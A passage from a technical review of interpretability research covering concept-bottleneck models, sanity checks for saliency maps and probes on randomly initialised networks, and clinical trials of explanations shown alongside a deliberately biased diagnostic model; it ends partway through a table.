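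For one photograph of a great grey shrike, the main contributions were 4.64 for a black mask across the eyes, 1.75 for a grey body with white underparts, 1.6 for white wingbars, 0.3 for a dark cap with a pale cheek and 0.23 for a light grey body with black wings. The other 273 concepts added up to 0.0. If we treat each of those as zero, the total is 8.52. The first three concepts make up 94 per cent of the total and the first four make up 97 per cent, so the count is four.

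An earlier measure counted the concepts with non-zero weights for each class. That restricts the vocabulary of a model with few classes, even though a varied class may need many concepts. For example, whole and peeled pineapples look different but belong to the same ImageNet class. Under the new measure, a bird model that averages five contributing concepts can still give weight to 271 of its 278 concepts.

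The measure describes one class's score, but a decision depends on how that score compares with the others. If a black eye mask accounts for a large part of the great grey shrike's score but adds just as much to a similar species' score, it contributes nothing to the shrike's lead over that species.

### Accuracy at five concepts per decision

| Images | Original network | M-CBM | Best earlier method tested |
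|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 76.67% | 73.70% | 69.12% |
| Skin lesions | 79.37% | 72.75% | 64.55% |
| ImageNet | 76.15% | 72.18% | 62.20% |

M-CBM scores 3 to 7 percentage points below the original network. On skin lesions and ImageNet, it beats the earlier methods by more than it loses to the original network. This comparison excludes the version of VLG-CBM that leaks information through its labels. M-CBM's errors are also easier to trace. In one case, it mistook a skin lesion for a basal cell carcinoma because it gave a high score to "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that score to zero produced the correct diagnosis.

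De Santis and colleagues ran the random-word test on their own method, using the bird data. Real concept names gave better accuracy than random words when three to five concepts contributed, but similar accuracy when ten or more did. Even with few concepts, random words did far better than chance, so limiting the number of concepts reduces leakage without removing it.

In another experiment, De Santis and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with an open model, InternVL3.5, which produced fewer and vaguer concepts. On birds, the quality of the concept predictions fell from 90 to 74, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, but accuracy fell only from 73.70 to 71.40 per cent. On ImageNet, quality fell by a similar amount and accuracy fell from 72.18 to 56.76 per cent. They suggest that leakage may have kept accuracy up on the birds, where separating the classes takes less information. If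 so, the bird results are weaker evidence for the named concepts than the ImageNet results.

They also admit that the step from image to concept remains opaque. The final layer is a readable list of weights, but the score for "blue-gray ovoid nests" comes from an ordinary network, and no systematic test can show whether it responds to the nests or to something that usually appears with them. Explaining that score would require another method, such as a saliency map, with all of that method's problems.

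### A surrogate whose vocabulary is concepts

Like TREPAN's decision trees, M-CBM is a more readable model built from a trained network. De Santis and colleagues describe the aim as an interpretable approximation of the original. But TREPAN learned from the network's answers, whereas M-CBM's final layer learns from the correct labels. The M-CBM results also measure accuracy, not fidelity, which is how often the new model gives the same answer as the original. Two bird classifiers that are right on 76.67 and 73.70 per cent of the same photographs could agree on anywhere from 50.4 to 97.0 per cent of them.

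This doesn't matter to a clinic that replaces the original network with M-CBM, because the concept contributions then belong to the model that makes the diagnosis. In return, the clinic accepts a few more mistakes. If it keeps the original network and uses M-CBM only to explain it, it should judge M-CBM by how often the two models agree, not by accuracy.

*Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) stays closer to the original network. It uses CLIP, which represents images and captions as vectors in a shared space. A sparse autoencoder again finds candidate concepts, and language models name them and filter out poor ones. An algorithm then selects the names whose text vectors, added together, most closely rebuild the image vectors. The method rebuilds each image's vector from only a few names, discards what they can't rebuild and applies a linear classifier to the rebuilt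 vector.

This classifier identified 84.80 per cent of birds correctly, compared with 84.54 per cent for a linear classifier on the unaltered image vectors. For skin tumours, the figures were 81.39 and 83.18 per cent. The gaps are small, so the rebuilt vectors keep most of the useful information. The names could still be wrong, because a large enough set of independent text vectors can rebuild any image vector, whatever the words mean. Using only a few names per image limits this problem, as using few contributing concepts does in M-CBM.

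### Complete sets of concepts

Kůr and colleagues distinguish two ways a set of concepts can be complete. Model completeness concerns whether the concept scores contain enough information to recover the network's outputs. Let C(x) be the scores for input x and f the original network. The model completeness error is the smallest average difference between f(x) and η(C(x)) that any function η could achieve.

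One available choice of η turns the scores back into activations and passes them through the rest of the original network. The error of this choice is the fidelity error. Together with the bound on rebuilt activations described earlier, this gives

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L · reconstruction error

where L is again the greatest sensitivity of the rest of the network to its activations. On an ImageNet network, the fidelity error was about a quarter of the upper limit when measured just before the final layer and a tenth when measured slightly earlier. Replacing the original second part with a newly trained one reduced the error by at most about 9 per cent, so the decoded scores were already close to the best use the researchers could find for them.

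Completeness error does not measure what the concepts mean. The two scores called "pizza" and "violin" have a completeness error of zero because both activations can be recovered from them. A set of concepts can therefore be perfectly complete because its scores leak all the information in the activations. A low completeness error is reassuring only if separate evidence shows that the scores match their names.

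Attribution completeness means that the concepts' contributions, plus a constant, add up exactly to the class score. SHAP and integrated gradients have the same property for features. It holds for concepts if the class score is a constant plus a weighted sum of the concept scores. Each concept's contribution is then the same whether we measure it by adding the concept to an empty input, removing it from the full one, or multiplying its score by the gradient. M-CBM's final layer has this form, so completeness holds for M-CBM's own class score.

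The agreement fails when the score multiplies concepts together, as it did for the refused loan. If the score is 0.5·c₁·c₂ and both concepts are present, adding either one to an empty input changes nothing, so both contributions are 0. Removing either one lowers the score by 0.5, so both contributions are 0.5. Neither pair adds up to the actual score of 0.5. Kůr and colleagues prove a limit on this discrepancy for smooth functions, but in their test with a non-linear decoder the limit was hundreds or thousands of times larger than the actual error, so it has little practical use.

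### A language model built on concepts

A language model works much like a classifier with very many classes, because it scores every token (a word or part of one) that it could produce. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs that has a concept bottleneck. It learned by filling in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one.

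Nobody had a suitable list of concepts for general text, so the team used a language model to tag 6.6 million documents and grouped the tags into more than 33,000 concepts. A smaller model then labelled the training text, which totalled over a trillion tokens. To check the concepts' names, the team showed people the words most characteristic of a concept and asked them to rate how well various names fitted. The automatic names scored 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people scored 3.50, and names of closely related concepts scored 2.72. This suggests that people can understand the concepts, but it doesn't show that the finished model uses them with the same meaning.

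Just before choosing a token, Steerling-8B divides its activations into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, is a weighted sum of vectors for the named concepts. The second, u, is a similar sum for three times as many unnamed concepts that the model learns on its own. The third, ε, is the remainder. The last layer is linear, so each token's score is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions. Together, k and u account for 88 per cent of the total size of these contributions in the base model and 89 per cent after training on instructions. The share that a reader could understand is smaller, because the concepts in u are unnamed.

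The model offers two other ways to trace an output. One lists similar passages from the training data, which may help someone check a fact, but Madsen and colleagues do not claim that those passages caused the output. The other uses integrated gradients to score the words of the prompt, with the model's symbol for a hidden token as the baseline. This symbol appeared constantly in training, so it is a far better stand-in for a missing word than a grey patch is for missing snow. But the calculation also uses blends of the symbol and the real word, and these blends never occurred in training. The scores also may not equal the effect of removing a word, which is how the paper defines input attribution.

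### The case against explaining afterwards

Madsen and colleagues argue that explanations made after training have no guarantee because ordinary training rewards only good predictions. They list the familiar problems with linear probes, gradients and masked inputs, and add that a language model's written reasoning may not match its computation. Sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points learn different units, and random baselines match trained autoencoders on some tests.

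This last objection also affects M-CBM. De Santis and colleagues report that its accuracy on birds varies by only 0.13 percentage points between runs, but all the runs used the same annotations. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much the list of concepts would change if they started again.

Madsen and colleagues propose two requirements for a faithful attribution. It must predict what happens when someone changes the model's input or concepts, and the change must be of a kind included in the model's training. They accept that post-hoc methods can sometimes succeed, so their argument is about what a user can rely on in advance. Much of the evidence on masked images and concept vectors supports their argument.

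Building concepts into a model doesn't guarantee that their names are accurate either. An exact sum shows how much the "sports" score contributed, but the name is misleading if the score also carries hidden information about gender, as in the paper's example. The team reduced this risk early in training by often replacing the predicted concepts with the correct ones, then phased this out so that the model would work without labels. During instruction training, a measure of overlap between named and unnamed concepts rose from 1.55 to 2.86, which makes it harder to tell which of the two produced an output.

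The exact sum also did not make the model easy to control at first. After the main training run, roughly a third of the concepts tested never became active, however strongly the team pushed the activations towards them. A short extra training phase aimed at control improved the results.

### What the concepts cost

The fairest test of the concept module's effect on performance compares models that differ only in whether they have it. Madsen and colleagues trained such pairs across a thousandfold range of computing power, for both next-token and fill-in models. They conclude that the module imposes a small performance penalty that stays fixed as models grow. The fitted trends support this, since prediction error fell faster with added computing power in the models with concepts. Part of that advantage is artificial, because the module made up 89 per cent of the smallest models and worsened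 their predictions, whereas it makes up 4 per cent of Steerling-8B. The paired tests cover only the smaller models, so the penalty at full size is extrapolated.

On seven standard benchmarks, the base version of Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 per cent. Six open models of similar size averaged 57.8 per cent, ranging from 48.2 to 67.3. Those models had used between 2 and 16 times as much computing power, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the concepts alone. The team also attributes some weaknesses to its own choices, such as hiding too many tokens late in training and including too little mathematics and code. The gap was wider after instruction training, with Steerling-8B averaging 33.6 per cent on six benchmarks and five comparable models averaging 45.4.

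## Explanations produced for networks with random weights

Researchers rarely know the correct explanation of a trained network's decisions, so a heat map or the name of a concept is hard to check. A network with random weights, however, has learned nothing. If a method gives much the same explanation for a random network as for a trained one, that explanation can't describe what the trained network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and applied it to several popular saliency maps.

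### Three ways to compute a saliency map

The simplest map shows the gradient of the class score at each pixel. The calculation, called backpropagation, starts at the score and works back through the layers. At each unit it receives a signal R, which is the effect on the score of a small change in that unit's output f. Most image networks use ReLU units, and a ReLU unit that outputs zero doesn't respond to small changes, so the calculation passes nothing back through it. Guided backpropagation adds a second condition:

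plain gradient: pass back R if f > 0, otherwise 0

guided backpropagation: pass back R if f > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0

Discarding the negative signals makes the maps look cleaner, but it can reverse the sign of a pixel's attribution. Suppose the score is 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 3·ReLU(x₁) and both pixels are positive. The gradient is −1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. Guided backpropagation drops the −3 and gives both pixels 2, even though brightening x₁ lowers the score.

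Grad-CAM starts from the network's last convolutional layer, which consists of several grids of activations. Each grid Aᵏ records where in the image some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the Z cells of each grid to get one weight per grid, adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

map = ReLU(Σ αₖAᵏ)

If two grids have weights of 0.5 and −0.2, a cell with activations of 4 and 1 gets a value of 1.8. A cell with activations of 0 and 3 gets −0.6, which Grad-CAM changes to 0. The grids are coarser than the image, so a variant called guided Grad-CAM adds fine detail by multiplying the resulting map by the guided backpropagation map.

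### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo and colleagues took Inception v3, an image network trained on ImageNet, and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages. They started with the layers nearest the output and worked down until no learned weights remained, recomputing the maps at each stage. They also randomised one layer at a time, and repeated the tests on smaller networks that recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing. They compared the maps by checking whether the pixels kept the same order of importance, with and without regard to sign, and by using two measures of visual structure.

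In a separate experiment, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained the smaller networks until they matched the shuffled labels on more than 95 per cent of the training images. A network can do this only by memorising the images, and these networks did no better than guessing on new ones. The researchers compare this to randomly reassigning the diagnoses in a set of CT scans. If an explanation stayed the same after that, it could not have been about the relationship between scan and diagnosis.

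| Map | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed | Changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Changed, with more disconnected patches |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changed | Changed, but still highlighted most of the digit |
| Integrated gradients | Kept the object's outline but not the signs | Kept the object's outline, with changed signs |

Guided Grad-CAM maps also hardly changed when the weights were random, even though Grad-CAM maps did. The paper's summary describes some methods as independent of the training data. This is too strong for guided backpropagation, whose maps changed when the labels were shuffled, though the result for random weights is much clearer.

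Integrated gradients gave a mixed result because, when the baseline is zero, they multiply an averaged gradient by the input. A black pixel with a value of zero gets an attribution of zero whatever the gradient, so a white digit on a black background stands out even if the gradient is random noise. On Inception, a viewer could still make out a bird in the map after several stages of randomisation, but the signed ranking of the pixels lost almost all resemblance to the original as soon as the top layers were random.

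### Why edges survive

The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a tool that marks sharp changes in an image's brightness without using a trained model. Edges often fall on the object a network is supposed to recognise, so a viewer can easily mistake them for evidence of what the network uses.

Adebayo and colleagues show how edges can appear in a gradient map without any training. They consider a network that applies one small filter across the image, passes the results through a ReLU and adds them up to get the score. The gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter's weights and on which nearby units are active. In an evenly lit area, the units are either all active or all inactive, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, the pattern of active units changes, and the gradient changes with it.

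Suppose each unit computes ReLU(0.5 × the pixel on its right − the pixel on its left). In an evenly lit area this is ReLU of a negative number, so the unit is off. Part of a row of pixels changes from dark to bright:

| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Only the two units next to the edge are active, and the map highlights the edge, though nobody trained the filter to detect edges.

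The plain gradient in this example keeps negative signals. Guided backpropagation discards them, which is probably why it did worse in deep networks. In a deep network, positive and negative signals partly cancel, and the result depends on the weights in every layer above. Without the negative signals there is less cancelling, so the map depends more on which units the image activates. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Nie, Zhang and Patel, who found that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also suggests that the altered gradients are responsible, since every method it tested that left gradients unmodified was sensitive to random weights.

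### Objections to the test

The result depends on the task. If the only thing in a picture is a handwritten digit, a correct map of a trained network should highlight the digit, and a map of a random network may well do so too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe this as confounding, because the task determines both what the network learns and which images the researcher uses to test the map. They propose averaging the difference between the trained and random networks' maps over several tasks t that could have produced the same image x:

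Λ(x) = Σ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · P(t | x)

Here S is the map, Mₜ is a network trained on task t and M′ is a random network.

They then designed tasks in which part of the picture was irrelevant. For example, they added rectangles or circles to some digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second. In another task, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. The trained network's map highlighted only the espresso, while a random network's map highlighted both.

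These examples refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on what a network has learned. The method is still unsafe for ordinary photographs of a single centred object, where its map looks much the same whether the network is trained or has random weights. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak a basis for choosing between methods, since both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation pass their version.

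The ranking of methods also depends on how researchers measure similarity. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examine SSIM, one of the measures of visual structure that Adebayo and colleagues used. For matching patches of two maps A and B, it contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. If both maps are independent random noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero, so the test records a large change. A map of pure noise would therefore get an excellent score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may account for part of their success.

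Two measures of how much an explanation has changed can disagree widely. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested an image classifier with a built-in explanation map. After full randomisation, the map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, which suggests almost no change, but the most important tenth of the patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

Binder and colleagues also object to randomising from the top down, because the lower layers keep their learned weights until the last stage. If those layers don't respond to a pixel, the layers above can't either, so a faithful map must give that pixel zero both before and after the layers above are randomised. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose random weights connect two equally large groups of units to a unit above, and one group is at least ten times as active as the other. If the stronger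 group's total contribution is positive, the weaker group has at most about a 3 per cent chance of matching or exceeding it.

Some networks have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its class scores remained similar, so its explanation should have too. A method that produced a completely different map would have done better on the randomisation test despite being less faithful to the network.

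For their own comparison, they used occlusion, replacing the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 images with blurred patches and measuring how much the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which shares out the score layer by layer, clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients. Several of the researchers had helped to develop LRP, and they acknowledge that occlusion has the usual problems of masked images. Still, the disagreement between the two tests is good evidence that the randomisation test shouldn't be used to rank methods. They recommend using it only to check whether random weights affect an explanation at all.

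*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposes two ways to repair the test. One reduces the effect of noise by sampling. The other avoids comparing maps and instead measures how much more complex an explanation becomes when all the weights are random. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still uses the original test but leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism.

Even with these repairs, passing the checks would not be enough to show that a method explains the network. Sarpong and Commey call the checks necessary but not sufficient. For example, a program could use the network's weights to seed a random number generator and draw the resulting noise as a map. The map would change whenever the weights did, so the program would easily pass, but the map would explain nothing. Integrated gradients pass if one keeps the signs, yet Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem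 shows that users still can't reliably infer from them whether raising a feature would help.

### Probes on an untrained language model

In 2009, Craig Bennett, Michael Miller and George Wolford put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining networks produce similar false discoveries, and that most of them are harder to fix.

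Its first demonstration uses a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations, like the linear separators used to find concept vectors. The researchers gave random weights to BERT, a language model, and fed it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. They averaged the activations over each sentence and trained a probe to predict whether the sentence was positive or negative. The probe did better than guessing, although the network had learned nothing about language.

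The researchers also looked for correlations between sentiment and individual components of the activations, and found some that were significant at the usual 5 per cent level. These are false discoveries like those in the salmon study. The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and they expect the correlations to disappear with that correction. The probe's success probably has a different cause. A random network still gives each word a consistent set of numbers, so a sentence containing "awful" produces different activations from one containing "superb". The probe can learn that difference from its own training examples.

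A better comparison is therefore with probes trained on random networks, not with guessing. The researchers repeat the analysis on B random copies of the network and calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If 4 of 100 random copies matched the trained network, p would be 5/101, or about 0.05. Even 20 copies are enough for p to fall below 0.05 if none of them matches the trained network.

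On 1,000 film-review sentences, probes beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of the 100 random copies. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. The researchers also tested whether Pythia-160m, a small language model, represents the locations of places. They kept its learned word vectors and randomised the layers above. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in latitude and longitude, and this figure fell to about 38 per cent after the random layers. The trained layers improved slightly on the word vectors, and by the final layer they did clearly better than the random ones.

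These results show that most of a successful probe's accuracy may come from the words themselves. A researcher who wants to know what training contributed should therefore report the difference between the trained and random networks. BERT may still represent sentiment, since its advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers and a test with more sentences might detect it.

### Autoencoders on untrained networks

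Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on the activations of trained and random versions of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model then described what each of 100 units per autoencoder responded to. The descriptions were scored by how well the language model could use them to tell examples with the correct words marked from examples with the wrong words marked.

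The scores were often similar for trained and random networks, especially the largest ones, but the smallest random networks scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. As a control, the researchers gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector, so the word no longer had a consistent representation. Scores then fell close to chance, which suggests that much of the apparent meaning comes from the text.

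A unit that responds only to the word "serendipitous" is easy to describe correctly, even in a random network, but the description reveals nothing the network learned. Heap and colleagues found that units from random networks usually responded to one word or a few, at every depth. In trained networks, units in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. They therefore claim only that a high average score isn't evidence of learned computation, not that autoencoders find nothing of value in trained networks. They also cite work on chess, where autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

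In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They fixed some of its parts at random values, or kept them close to those values, and trained the rest. On a trained language model, these restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for how well descriptions fitted their units, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. When the units were used to edit specific facts, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. In one of the restricted versions, training could still turn the directions by up to about 37 degrees, so it had some room to learn.

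Another test used artificial activations made from 3,200 known components, so the components each autoencoder found could be checked against the real ones. When the components varied in frequency, as concepts do in real text, all four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the components and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. When every component was equally common, the fourth recovered 99.9 per cent and the others almost none. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations fairly well from units that don't correspond to the real components, though how often this happens depends on its design and the data.

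### Four kinds of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four problems that researchers often group together as unreliability. The examples in the table come from the cases discussed so far.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result varies with the sample, the random seed or the number of tests | Two runs of LIME select different features |
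| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted type fits badly | No list of visible patches can express "this photograph is sepia" |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two different surrogates match the same table of scores |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The method measures something other than what the researcher reports | A probe detects sentiment, and the researcher concludes that the network computes it |

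Larger samples and standard corrections reduce estimation error, and comparisons with random networks expose many mismatched claims. The paper describes non-identifiability as the deeper problem because more data of the same kind won't solve it.

Too little evidence can cause non-identifiability. In the invented court, for example, a rule about age and a rule about living with one's parents matched nearly all the same decisions.

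It can also arise because the network does the same thing in more than one way. The paper gives a small example, illustrated here with snow and wolves. Suppose a network has two inner units, A and B, that each switch on when there is snow, and the network answers "wolf" if either is on. Three possible explanations are that the network relies on A alone, on B alone, or on both. To test "A alone", a researcher switches B off. The answers stay the same, so the explanation passes. "B alone" also passes when the researcher switches off A instead.

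Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, since "A alone" and "B alone" are equally simple. But the researcher can ask further questions by forcing one unit on when there is no snow:

| Situation | Network | "A alone" predicts | "B alone" predicts | "Both" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | wolf | wolf | wolf | wolf |
| No snow | husky | husky | husky | husky |
| No snow, A forced on | wolf | wolf | husky | wolf |
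| No snow, B forced on | wolf | husky | wolf | wolf |

Only "both" answers every question correctly. If at least one explanation does so, adding questions can reduce the number of explanations that fit but never increase it. We knew which units to force on in this example, but a large network may have backup routes that operate only on certain inputs, and nobody knows in advance which changes will reveal them.

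Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem describes the reverse problem, in which one attribution fits many different models.

### Explanations as answers to chosen questions

The paper's proposal is to treat every explanation as a surrogate. It uses the word more broadly than for a model that imitates a classifier's outputs. A surrogate here is any simpler description that answers a chosen set of questions about the network, including questions about its inner units. A researcher has to specify three things: the questions and how much each one matters (μ), the permitted forms of explanation (E), and a measure of error (D). The best explanation e is the member of E with the smallest average error

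L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

Each question counts in proportion to its weight under μ. If exactly one explanation has the smallest error, the task is identifiable. If several do, the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of choosing one arbitrarily.

The paper's table of methods includes feature attributions, concept-based explanations and probes. It has no row for models that imitate the whole classifier, such as TREPAN's decision tree, but they fit the scheme easily.

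| Explanation | Questions | Permitted forms | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | What score does the classifier give to this input and altered versions of it? | A sum with one contribution per feature | Difference between the sum and the classifier's score |
| Imitation of the whole classifier | Which class does the classifier assign to each input in a population? | For example, decision trees with at most 15 splits | Share of inputs on which the two disagree |
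| Concept-based explanation | How does the score respond when a concept's activations change? | Models that depend on named concepts | Difference between the predicted and actual response |
| Probe | Which property do these activations indicate? | Simple classifiers, often linear | Share of wrong predictions |

The scheme is broader than Han and colleagues' framework for attribution methods because it covers methods that use the network's internals. It also shows when an explanation answers no clear question. In the example with two pixels, the plain gradient correctly predicts that raising x₁ by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.1. Read the same way, the guided backpropagation map predicts a rise of 0.2. Anyone defending that map has to say what other question it answers, which is a more demanding test than checking whether the map changes when the weights are random.

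The scheme doesn't determine which questions to ask, and the paper concedes that a researcher could choose questions, or permitted forms, that make a favoured explanation come out best. Under its proposal, researchers would state their choices so that a reader can recognise a restriction to a few candidates as an assumption rather than a finding. They would also report the remaining error and the uncertainty, and compare the result with a suitable alternative, such as a random network, a partly trained one or one with shuffled labels.

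### Alternative views

The paper argues that many of the improvements so far, including random baselines and limits on how complex a probe can be, are themselves statistical remedies. This is its reply to the possible objection that the field needs better methods rather than more statistics. The paper is right about probes, but guided backpropagation can be fixed more simply by keeping the negative signals.

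A realist holds that a network carries out one particular algorithm and that an explanation should find it. The paper doesn't reject this view, but points out that a realist still needs evidence that rules out the other candidate algorithms. In the snow example, the network uses both units, and the researcher could establish this only by forcing units on.

Others would choose between equally good explanations by simplicity or similar virtues. The paper accepts using such preferences to narrow the permitted forms, but they can't distinguish "A alone" from "B alone".

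Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg's view of explanations as summary statistics of a function fits the scheme when the question is about what a classifier outputs. The paper argues that this view is not enough for a claim such as "this unit carries out this step", which is about what would happen if someone changed the unit. This seems right, but many explanations given to applicants or patients make no claim about inner units, and the simpler view may be enough for those explanations.

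A pragmatist would judge explanations, or interpretable models like Rudin's, by whether they help with a real task. The paper shares this aim but warns that a test of usefulness without a baseline can also produce false discoveries, because an explanation for a random network might be just as "useful". The scheme doesn't cover studies of what people understand from an explanation, since those measure the reader's understanding rather than how well the explanation fits the network. It also isn't meant for exploratory work, where researchers are still looking for hypotheses to test.

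## Clinicians shown explanations of a biased diagnostic model

The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical software, has asked developers to let clinicians review the reasoning behind an AI model's output. The hope is that seeing what a model relied on will help doctors notice when it relied on the wrong thing. Sarah Jabbour, Michael Sjoding, Jenna Wiens and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023.

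The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a likely cause. The Hospitalist reports that the trial measured accuracy as the share of these assessments that were correct.

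Each clinician first judged two cases without AI, then six with a model's predictions. Three predictions came from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or older. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heat map of the X-ray with each prediction, while the other 231 saw only the prediction.

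Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The table gives the change from that figure, in percentage points, and the resulting accuracy.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (about 76%) | +4.4 (about 77%) |
| Biased | −11.3 (about 62%) | −9.1 (about 64%) |

The heat maps did not undo the harm, since clinicians who saw them with the biased model were still 9.1 points below baseline (95 per cent confidence interval 4.9 to 13.2). The maps may have reduced the harm slightly, but the estimated benefit of about 2 points could easily be chance (interval from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2).

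The maps did contain signs of the model's bias. According to Malcom and Smith, they highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But the maps only helped clinicians notice the highlighted bone. Clinicians still had to infer for themselves that the model was responding to age and was therefore probably overestimating the likelihood of pneumonia.

### Trials since 2023

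Later studies of models that are usually right have found little or no benefit from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5 per cent accurate on their own, 87.7 per cent with an AI prediction and 88.5 per cent when they also saw a SmoothGrad map. The last increase was not statistically significant.

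Explanations modelled on how dermatologists reason did somewhat better. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9 per cent accuracy with predictions alone and 82.7 per cent when explanations were added. With explanations, 34 of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Experience may explain some differences of this kind. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians gained most from explanations and experts did not benefit significantly.

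Wrong predictions remain the harder problem. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) reports a survey of 33 physicians, 88 per cent of whom agreed that an AI system should explain its diagnosis. Half of the participants trusted false diagnoses that came with explanations, though this figure alone doesn't show that the explanations caused the trust. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) reports an experiment with 28 health professionals in which high AI confidence scores increased trust but made people rely on the system too much, which lowered their accuracy.

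The best evidence that explanations can help comes from a study by Senoner and colleagues. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) cites its finding that experts with saliency maps were more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones. One possible reason for the difference from Jabbour's trial is that it is easier for an expert to check whether anything is wrong at a highlighted spot than to diagnose a bias in the model.

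Another approach is to withhold doubtful predictions instead of explaining them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians. Withholding them reduced the overall harm from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer uncritically, but the clinicians missed more cases of disease. The researchers chose which predictions to withhold using the true diagnoses, which a hospital wouldn't have, and added some deliberate errors for realism.

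### Predicting what a classifier will do

Jabbour's trial measured whether clinicians diagnosed patients correctly, which depends on their medical knowledge as well as on the explanation. A more direct test of an explanation is whether people can predict the classifier's output on a new input, a property called simulatability. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) measures how well people identify birds and how well they predict a bird classifier's output, and points out that someone can name the bird correctly and still fail to predict the classifier's mistake.

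Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five kinds of explanation for two classifiers on 32 undergraduates. One classifier labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used tabular personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. In the first test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. In the second test, they saw an input and the model's output, then predicted its output for an altered version of the input.

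The researchers balanced the examples between right and wrong predictions, so students could not succeed by giving the true answer. The table shows the change in the students' accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw explanations. It groups the same responses by type of data and, separately, by type of test.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income data | New inputs | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
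| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
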